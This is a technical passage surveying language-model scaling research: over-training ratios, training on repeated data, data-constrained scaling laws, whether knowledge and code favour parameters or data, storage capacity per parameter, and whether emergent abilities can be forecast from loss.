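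The two columns differ for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks but use only a few for each token. The active parameters determine the compute per token. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the 20-to-1 rule from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it is unclear whether to compare it with the total or the active count. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are close to Chinchilla's ratio by total parameters, but at least 20 times that ratio by active parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and August 2025.

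Developers often train several sizes of model on the same text, which can give the smaller ones a high ratio without any calculation about future use. Meta, for example, trained both the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, which is 286 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 29 for the larger. Still, reducing the compute needed to run a model is a major reason for over-training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are up to 100 times over-trained by Chinchilla's standard, to save compute both in deployment and in reinforcement learning, where models also have to generate a lot of text.

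### Repeated data

A developer who runs out of suitable text can train on the same text again. Each pass through the text is an epoch, and R epochs over U unique tokens make D = U × R training tokens. Chinchilla's formula includes D but not U or R, so it predicts the same loss from 10 billion fresh tokens as from ten epochs over 1 billion tokens.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. To describe what happens with more, they replaced D with an effective number of tokens:

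D_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1) / R*))]

R* is a fitted constant. With few repeats, D_eff is close to U × R, but it can never exceed U × (1 + R*), however long training continues. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" applies a similar discount to parameters when a model is large for its dataset.

This formula allows extra epochs to become useless but never harmful, so it does not account for overfitting, in which a model gets worse on new text because it increasingly fits peculiarities of its training text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 to 100 million unique tokens. At a fixed model size, the loss on new text was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the loss on the training text kept falling. Larger models reached their lowest loss on new text earlier.

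Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore kept the original formula and added a penalty for overfitting. Its simplest version is

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. With a single epoch the penalty is zero and the Chinchilla formula returns. It increases with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. A more flexible version, in which each further epoch does more damage than the last, fitted their runs better.

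They tested this version by asking three laws how to use 500 million unique tokens, training the recommended models and measuring perplexity:

| Law | Best choice for 10¹⁹ operations | Perplexity | Best choice for 2 × 10¹⁹ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 epochs | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 epochs | 19.34 |
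| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

A developer following either of the older laws would have doubled the compute and got a worse model. The best model in the table processed 0.7 tokens per parameter, including repeated tokens.

Chai and Xiong (2026) give quite different advice in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They found that a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted law predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or about 16 tokens per parameter counting repeats. Using more compute than that raises the predicted loss, however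 a developer divides it between model size and epochs.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The runs behind Chai and Xiong's recommendation all used at least 5 tokens per parameter, so they could not have revealed an optimum at 0.7. Chai and Xiong also used the same training recipe throughout, and the recipe affects how much repetition a model tolerates. For example, Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the standard weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

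### Baron and colleagues' law for a fixed dataset

Baron and colleagues took this further by changing the recipe as the model grows. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, present their results for the research group Q Labs. The law has Chinchilla's three terms, the overfitting penalty from Lovelace and colleagues, and a new term for ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several models:

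L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ − G

G = F / (N^ν × U^ε × R^ρ) × (1 − 1 / M)^μ

M is the number of models in the ensemble. The gain G is zero for one model and rises towards a ceiling as M grows.

Ensembling helps because models trained on the same text make partly different errors, which tend to cancel in the average. Errors that come from the shared dataset remain. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model of twice the width trained with the same compute. Baron and colleagues also used a method that takes less compute, averaging copies of one model saved at different points in a single run. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate so that the copies would differ.

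They also fitted rules for choosing the training settings. The best weight decay increased steeply with both model size and the number of epochs. With these settings, loss kept falling as they spent more compute on a fixed dataset, whereas it eventually rose under earlier recipes. At 16 times the compute used for fitting, the rules still came within 0.01 nats of the best loss.

The figures that attract the most attention are extrapolations far beyond this. For 5 trillion unique tokens and 10²⁹ operations, the law gives over 300 parameters per token, counting every model in the ensemble. That is about 7,000 times as many as under Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter. By Epoch AI's figures, 10²⁹ operations is about 2,600 times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. Some of the experiments behind the rules for weight decay used only 50 million tokens.

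The comparison with Chinchilla also needs care because the 20-to-1 rule assumes plentiful text. If the dataset cannot grow, Chinchilla's formula also favours ever larger models, since A / N^α keeps shrinking as N rises. The tested result still shows that the point at which more compute stops helping depends on the training recipe as well as the data. However, the enormous ensembles would be very expensive to run, so a developer with little text and many users would have to compromise on performance.

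### Better data and better recipes

Even with plenty of text and a fixed ratio, the choice of text matters. Patel and Han tried to separate its effect from that of better model recipes (the network's design, optimiser and training settings). They took a public dataset and an openly published recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of datasets and recipes using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

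At 10¹⁹ operations, they attributed a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. A 12-fold gain means reaching the same score with a twelfth of the compute. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, and adding their effects explained 88% of the variance in scores. If the two gains multiply fully, the total is about 44-fold.

The split may not hold for large models. Chinchilla used almost 60,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare, while a large model may do better with a bigger, less selective dataset than with many epochs of a small one. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure. The tests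 may also overstate the gain from data. Some recent datasets were built using classifiers trained to pick text that improves models' performance, so part of the 12-fold gain could come from selecting text that suits this kind of test.

Results from larger models confirm that data and recipes matter a great deal, but do not show how much each contributes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that activates at most 16 billion parameters per token and performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion. The paper attributes the smaller model's broad knowledge partly to more diverse training data. The AI company Magic matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the training compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) attributes this to tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data.

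### Forecasting from compute or model size

Training compute alone is not enough to predict a model's loss. For a model with Chinchilla's compute and 20 tokens per parameter, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens takes the same compute, but the predicted loss is 2.03, which a compute-optimal model could reach with about a sixth of the compute. Both predictions assume that no text is repeated and that the training recipe is unchanged. Repeating text could raise the loss, and a better recipe could lower it.

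Parameter count is no more reliable on its own, and even parameters, unique tokens and epochs together don't fully determine the loss. Chai and Xiong found that models with the same values for all three could differ in loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text, depending on whether they were trained on each portion of the data several times in a row or with the repeats spread out.

Two models with different losses on the same text assign different probabilities to at least some of its tokens, so they have learned different things. Compute or size alone therefore cannot determine what a model learns. A forecaster cannot fully correct for this by multiplying compute by a single efficiency factor, because the factor varies with the text. Magic's recipe needed 21 times less compute than DeepSeek-V4-Pro to reach the same loss on mathematics papers, and 127 times less on worked solutions to mathematics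 problems.

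## Do knowledge and reasoning need different balances of parameters and data?

Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises the average loss over a mixture of text, but the best ratio for one skill may be quite different. Experiments agree fairly well that recalling facts benefits from more parameters than this ratio suggests. Experiments on reasoning have produced conflicting results, partly because researchers measure it with tests as different as code completion, school mathematics problems and logic puzzles.

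### How an average can hide two skills

Suppose the losses on factual text and on code each follow a Chinchilla formula with exponents of 0.35. This example uses invented constants and leaves out the irreducible losses.

| Text | Model penalty | Training penalty | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 500 / N^0.35 | 1,120 / D^0.35 | 10 |
| Code | 400 / N^0.35 | 1,455 / D^0.35 | 40 |
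| Half of each | 450 / N^0.35 | 1,287.5 / D^0.35 | 20 |

The average of the two formulas is another Chinchilla formula. A researcher who measured only the average would get a perfect fit, with no sign that it had two parts. Two models could also have the same average loss but different strengths:

| Model | Loss on facts | Loss on code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.143 | 0.146 | 0.144 |
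| 35 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.144 |

### Separate optima for facts and code

In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in real models. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. They used Chinchilla's equal-compute method to find the best model size at each budget, but measured loss on the correct answers to test questions instead of on general text.

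The researchers used 19 datasets, nine for knowledge and ten for code, which stood in for reasoning. The knowledge tests had to depend on memory, so they removed the passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and kept only the MMLU subjects that rely mainly on knowledge. They formed their hypotheses on nine of the datasets and checked them on the other ten.

At a given compute budget, the best model was larger than the general optimum for every knowledge dataset, and smaller but trained on more text for every code dataset. This pattern held in both groups of datasets, but the held-out knowledge questions were a limited check because they came from the same four collections as the earlier ones.

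Roberts and colleagues also took the general optimum from the curve Meta published for Llama 3, whose validation data are not public. The gap between knowledge and code is therefore more certain than the position of either one relative to that optimum. On one code test, SWE-bench, the optimal model size at the two lowest budgets was smaller than any size tested, and they left the test out of their averages.

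### Changing the data mix

About 58% of the training documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code, an imbalance that could have produced the result by itself. If only a share f of the training text helps with a skill, the penalty for limited training data on that skill becomes B / (f × D)^β. If the exponents for model size and data are equal, the best model size at a fixed budget grows as the square root of f. The best model size for knowledge would then be about 1.7 times that for code, even if the two skills scaled identically.

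To separate the two explanations, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from about 11% to over 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. They trained 16 models on each mix. Increasing the share of text relevant to a skill lowered the loss on that skill and increased its optimal model size, as the calculation predicts. But when the two skills had equal shares of relevant text, the optimal model size was still larger for knowledge, and it rose faster as the share increased. The two optimal sizes matched only when there was about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

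This is good evidence that the mix does not explain the whole difference. However, Roberts and colleagues ran these experiments only at their smallest budget, and the knowledge results were noisy. They also identified factual text by its source, which is a rough method because most kinds of writing contain facts.

The data mix may not always matter this much. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that the best ratio was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter under several methods of selecting training text and showed no clear trend as compute increased.

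### The choice of validation set

To find a single optimum, a developer has to choose text on which to measure loss. Roberts and colleagues tried three validation sets: web pages from FineWeb, educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, and code from The Stack. As they increased the share of code in training, loss rose on both sets of web pages and fell on The Stack. Loss on each set closely followed results on either the knowledge tests or the code tests, and no set represented a balance of the two.

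With the original training mix, the choice of set changed the estimated best model size by over 30% at the smallest budget and by over 10% at each of the three largest. With some other mixes, the change at the smallest budget was almost 50%.

Choosing the wrong validation set may do little harm, although Roberts and colleagues call the choice critical. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, making a model 30% too large at their smallest budget raises the loss by only about 0.005, from roughly 3.03. Their result is more important as evidence that a loss measures performance on a particular collection of text, so the "optimal" size is optimal only for that text.

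### How much knowledge fits in a parameter

Roberts and colleagues suggest that the best model size is larger for facts than for code because facts are harder to compress. A rule can cover many cases, while unrelated facts each take up space. They did not test this explanation, but there is direct evidence of how much space facts need.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. A program chose these values and a pronoun at random, except that the employer determined the place of work. There were about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so describing one person takes about 47.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of combinations.

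The researchers then calculated how much of this a model had learned. They ignored the loss on stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" and added up the loss on the words that stated the facts. For each person,

bits learned = 47.6 − (summed loss in nats) / ln 2

A model that has stored every fact has a loss of zero and has learned all 47.6 bits. One that has stored only the lists of possible cities, employers and so on assigns equal probability to each option, so its loss is 33 nats and it has learned nothing about the individual. Because the values are random, no general rule can predict them, and the model has to store them in its parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li also counted the information needed to specify which names occur, then divided the total by the number of parameters.

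The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. This held for models from 1 million to 500 million parameters, regardless of depth or width. Data on 10 million people contained about 516 million bits, so a model would need roughly 260 million parameters to store it. Extrapolating, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

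The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on how it is trained. Models reached 2 bits per parameter only after encountering each fact 1,000 times, and stored about 1 bit after 100 encounters. Adding seven times as much junk text as useful text cut the capacity for useful facts 20-fold at 100 encounters, but only 1.3-fold at 1,000. Estimates also vary with the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the 2-bit figure and a 2025 estimate of about 3.6 bits by Morris and colleagues, and gives a range of 2 to 4.

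A storage limit helps explain why knowledge needs parameters, but it does not directly explain the optima that Roberts and colleagues found. The sample biography has 54 words. At 26 parameters and 1,000 encounters per person, filling a model to its limit would take more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, about 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. At ordinary ratios, training on such facts would end long before the model's storage was full. Storage could still be the tighter limit for common facts, because real text repeats them far more often than rare ones.

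### Why code might favour data

Studies of models trained only on code also find that it favours data, though they explain it differently. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted a Chinchilla formula to 117 runs and obtained

L = 0.219 + 534 / N^0.485 + 76 / D^0.298

They then compared three models at a budget of about 5 × 10²¹ operations, much larger than in those runs. The loss was 0.2568 at 20 tokens per parameter, 0.2538 at 150 and 0.2585 at 424. These are small differences between single runs, but the best ratio was close to the one the scaling laws had predicted.

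The exponents show that larger models improved more on code than on ordinary language, even though the best balance for code leans toward data. The penalty for limited model size shrinks quickly as models grow, while the penalty for limited data shrinks slowly as data is added, so limited data soon becomes the main obstacle. Luo and colleagues suggest that code is repetitive, so a model has to process many tokens to encounter anything new. That could be true whether the model learns general procedures or a large stock of common snippets.

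These results are hard to reconcile with the Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues found similar exponents for code and web pages and inferred that their results did not depend on the dataset. Two kinds of text can share an exponent and still have different best ratios, because an exponent describes only how fast the best size grows. But the model-size exponents for code also differ, at 0.38 in Luo and colleagues' formula and 0.53 in the Chinchilla study.

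"Code" may also be too broad a category. In another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on seven programming languages separately. More data helped more than larger models in every language, but the best ratio varied, leaning further towards data for Python than for Rust. Roberts and colleagues likewise found a wider gap between knowledge and code when they used only Python tests.

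In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) generated text from artificial grammars of increasing complexity and measured how far the file-compression program gzip could shrink it. The harder the text was to compress, the more the optimal balance favoured data over parameters. This contradicts the idea that rules favour data because they compress well. Real code compresses better than ordinary language, so this result implies that code should favour parameters, but Roberts and colleagues found the opposite.

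This is weak evidence against them, since Pandey used at most 100 million tokens and several of the fitted formulas had a negative irreducible loss, which is impossible. Compression may also mean different things in the two papers. Text generated by a complicated grammar is hard for gzip to compress, but a model can still learn the grammar's rules from enough examples, whereas random facts have no rules to learn.

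### Conflicting results from public models

Another approach is to compare models that already exist. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, analysed 12 benchmarks across 30 families of models. They looked for a few underlying skills that would explain why scores rise and fall together, and modelled each skill as

skill = a + b × log N + c × log D + d × log N × log D

where a differs between families. They named three skills after the benchmarks most closely tied to them: reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Their optima for reasoning and knowledge are the reverse of what Roberts and colleagues found, with reasoning favouring parameters and knowledge favouring data.

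The conflict arises partly because the papers label tests differently. Roberts and colleagues used MMLU as a knowledge test, but *Sloth* classes it mainly as "reasoning". Its "knowledge" category consists of grade-school science questions and two tests of common sense, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

But *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which extends the same data to 285 models, reverses some of the results for the same benchmarks. It ties each of four skills to a single test. The table compares the two analyses at similar budgets (5.8 × 10²¹ operations for *Sloth* and 4.0 × 10²¹ for the later paper):

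| Analysis | Skill | Best parameters | Best tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sloth* | Reasoning (including MATH and BBH) | 5.4 billion | 0.18 trillion |
| *Sloth* | Knowledge (including HellaSwag) | 0.16 billion | 6.0 trillion |
| *Latent Variable Framework* | MATH, difficult mathematics problems | 0.07 billion | 9.5 trillion |
| *Latent Variable Framework* | HellaSwag, common sense | 4.45 billion | 0.15 trillion |
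| *Latent Variable Framework* | BBH, logic and language puzzles | 4.45 billion | 0.15 trillion |

The later paper describes its results as consistent with those of Roberts and colleagues. That is fair for MATH and HellaSwag but not for BBH, which largely tests reasoning yet favours parameters.

Neither analysis gives a realistic optimum. At a fixed compute budget, log N + log D is constant, so if the last term of the formula is small, predicted skill changes linearly with log N as parameters replace tokens. The best choice is then always at one end of the allowed range. Both papers set that range by the smallest and largest values in their data, and many of their "optima" are those limits. A slight change in the estimated effects of N and D can move the optimum from one limit to the other.

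These comparisons are also observational, and when the models in a family are trained on the same text, comparing them shows little about the effect of more data. Controlled training runs provide much better evidence on this question.

### Separating storage from computation

Mixture-of-experts models allow a more precise test because a developer can add parameters without increasing the computation per token. For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained such models on 125 billion tokens. They varied the number of experts (the alternative blocks in each layer) from 8 to 256, and the number used for each token from 2 to 16.

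Adding experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss and improved results on HellaSwag and TriviaQA. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, results improved up to a point and then sometimes got worse while the pretraining loss was still falling. Accuracy peaked at about 20 tokens per parameter, counting the parameters in all the experts. Two coding tests showed a similar reversal when the models used many parameters per token.

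This is the clearest case where a single loss doesn't show that skills are moving in opposite directions. Neither reinforcement learning on GSM8K nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed the decline, so it was not just due to the models using what they knew poorly. At the same ratio of tokens to total parameters, models that used more experts per token did better on reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on computation per token, and that with too many experts each one gets too little training.

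The experiments used a fixed amount of text, so adding experts always reduced tokens per parameter. With more text, the best number of experts for reasoning might be higher. Still, other work is consistent with the distinction between storage and computation. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) finds that mixture-of-experts models match ordinary models with the same total parameters on memory-intensive tasks but do worse on reasoning. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters for each token, yet ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

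### From scaling curves to mechanisms

The experiments do not establish that large models contain a store of facts and a separate set of reasoning circuits, each with its own scaling law. Roberts and colleagues measured how much probability a model gave to a reference answer, and did not examine its internal activity. Much of the text in a program is punctuation, standard syntax and repeated names, so a model can lower its loss on code without getting better at working out what the program should do. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of reasoning may scale differently from code. Performance on school mathematics peaked at a much lower ratio in Nakamura and colleagues' models than performance on code did in Luo and colleagues', but the models' architectures differ, which makes the two ratios hard to compare.

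The capacity results come closer to predicting internal patterns, because a model has to store random facts somewhere in its parameters. But they predict only how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the MLP layers from some models, and these models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 encounters with each fact, so the limit does not determine which components hold the facts.

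The amount of knowledge a model stores does not determine how usable the facts are. Models stored almost as many bits per parameter when each person had only one fixed biography as when the wording varied. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that models trained on such fixed wording could recite the text but answer almost no questions about the people in it.

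## Can falling loss forecast abilities that seem to appear suddenly?

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tests stay at chance level across a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. This is often because strict scoring gives no credit for partial progress. On a few tests, however, models seem to make no useful progress until their loss is low enough, and nobody has found a way to calculate that loss in advance. Forecasts of particular test scores have become fairly accurate, with typical errors of two or three percentage points, but they depend on keeping the training data and recipe fixed and on seeing some measurable sign of the ability in smaller models.

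### Abilities missing from smaller models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. As training compute grows, scores on these tasks stay close to chance up to some point and then rise well above chance. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that the larger ones would fail too.

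One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers thought the cause might be the model's design or its training objective and suggested trying a model of similar size that could use the text on both sides of a word. Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

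Wei and colleagues recognized that the same ability could appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM was also trained with less compute. Better training data and design differences may explain this, but nobody has tested them separately because the experiments would cost too much.

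### How strict scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match score gives credit only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability p^10.

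| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens in ten | Chance that the whole answer is right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two of the five errors, but the exact-match score barely rises. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 removes only one and a half errors, yet the score rises by 49 percentage points. A small test makes the contrast look even sharper, because a model that rarely succeeds will often score exactly zero and seem to lack the ability. On 100 questions, the model in the top row has a 91% chance of scoring zero.

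The general formula follows from the definition of loss. If the loss on each token of the correct answer is ℓ, then p = e^(−ℓ), and an answer of length L is right with probability

accuracy = p^L = e^(−L × ℓ)

Loss can fall along a smooth power law while accuracy stays near zero and then rises steeply, especially for longer answers. This follows if the chance of getting a whole answer right is the product of the chances of getting each token right. That formula is an approximation because it assumes errors are independent, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that real errors are not.

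"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether the choice of metric explains such jumps, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped with model size when the answers were four or five digits long. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be changed, added or deleted to correct an answer, performance improved gradually with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers right, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

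Gaps between model sizes can also make a curve look steeper than it is. Researchers in one study had access to four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so they could not observe what happens between the last two sizes, a 26-fold increase.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" relies on published results for other model families. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that awards a point only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. That share may partly reflect how often tasks use those metrics. LaMDA's public outputs allowed a more direct test. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

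### What the scoring explanation leaves open

The reply works best for arithmetic and other tasks with long answers, where p^L describes how small improvements compound. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while the usual scores stayed flat. But many of their examples are classification tasks, in which the model makes a single choice, so errors can't compound.

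The jump still matters even when another metric improves smoothly. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and someone who needs perfect ten-token answers will find the model in the table nearly useless at p = 0.7 and fairly useful at 0.95. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether such an ability should still count as emergent. For forecasting, it matters more whether researchers can identify the smooth metric beforehand and predict how fast it will improve. Wei and colleagues could not use their loss measurements to predict at what scale the scores would rise.

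Some abilities may be impossible for small models. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the metric would not give a shallower model that ability. This is a counterexample to the claim that all emergence is an artefact of scoring, but it does not show that any of the abilities in Wei and colleagues' collection depends on such a limit. The limit also concerns depth, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out.

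### Comparing models at equal loss

Loss may be a better guide than model size to when an ability appears. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. All the models used the same tokeniser, architecture and mixture of English and Chinese text, so their losses were comparable. The researchers saved and tested a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, so small and large models can be compared at the same loss.

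Du and colleagues also trained 28 models from scratch, each to the end of its own learning-rate schedule, to avoid relying only on checkpoints saved partway through training. These models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The team tested all its models on 12 datasets.

In both experiments, models with equal loss got nearly equal scores, whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Those four were the MMLU exam questions, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the GSM8K school math problems, and a Chinese translation of the GSM8K problems.

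Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. In their formula, the score stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, then rises as the loss falls further. Model size can seem to matter so much because earlier developers often trained every model in a family on the same amount of text, so only the larger models got below the threshold.

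The corrected Chinchilla formula can illustrate how the required size depends on the amount of text. These combinations all give a predicted loss of 2.2:

| Training tokens | Parameters needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 6.7 billion | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| 300 billion | 2.8 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ |
| 3 trillion | 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²² |

By this formula, a model with fewer than about 0.8 billion parameters would never reach a loss of 2.2, however much text it was trained on. The threshold and the formula come from different text and tokenisers, so these figures illustrate how a single loss threshold could appear at very different model sizes, but they are not a forecast. In Wei and colleagues' collection, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, but Du and colleagues found the same turning point in all three of their large runs,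 including one with 1.5 billion parameters.

Du and colleagues also checked whether strict scoring had produced the threshold. On MMLU and C-Eval, the average probability of the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached about the same point. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, so a lower score is better. On questions with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, so a model that is only guessing can halve its score by becoming less confident. In their tests, the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss fell below the threshold. Reduced confidence in guesses could also explain some of LaMDA's smooth improvement under this metric.

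Scoring alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the two exams. The evidence on mathematics is weaker because Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match and didn't check it with a continuous metric.

The link between loss and ability also held reasonably well in models from other developers. Du and colleagues took the losses and scores of four LLaMA models from published charts, and most of the points fell on a common curve. Early in training, however, the largest model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence".

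Liu and colleagues' finding that models with nearly the same loss can perform differently on downstream tasks need not contradict this. Du and colleagues point out that those models were close to the lowest achievable loss and had been trained further on the tasks, whereas their own models answered from prompts alone.

Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it, which is the main weakness for forecasting. They suggest that the four datasets are harder than the other eight, but they have no method for calculating a threshold from a task's difficulty. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their text and tokeniser. A developer whose model has a loss of 2.4 would not know whether its scores on a new task were about to rise or would stay flat through another hundredfold increase in compute.

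### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A multiple-choice score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. In this invented example, three models give steadily more probability to the correct answer on two questions, but only the large model gets one right:

| Model | Correct option, both questions | Best wrong option, question A | Result | Best wrong option, question B | Result |
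|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 3% | Wrong | 3% | Wrong |
| Medium | 4% | 5% | Wrong | 5% | Wrong |
| Large | 8% | 6% | Right | 9% | Wrong |

Models give the listed answer options low probabilities because they spread most of their probability over other continuations. As a model learns what kind of answer fits, it may give more probability to both the correct option and a plausible wrong one. A forecast of the correct option's probability alone is not enough to predict which will be higher.

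Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' results and their training compute at each step from raw probability to final score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the correct answer. When they rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100% over the listed options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

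Using the Brier score did not restore predictability, even though Schaeffer and his earlier co-authors had used it to smooth LaMDA's curves. The score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options, so making the metric continuous solves only part of the problem. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that researchers might find separate scaling laws for those probabilities, which tend to change along with the probability of the correct option.

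These correlations are for individual questions, but a benchmark score averages results from hundreds or thousands of questions. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so the total score can be easier to predict than the results on most individual questions. But averaging can't remove a shift that affects many questions in the same way, such as when models of a certain size all learn the same tempting mistake.

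### How often the trends are regular

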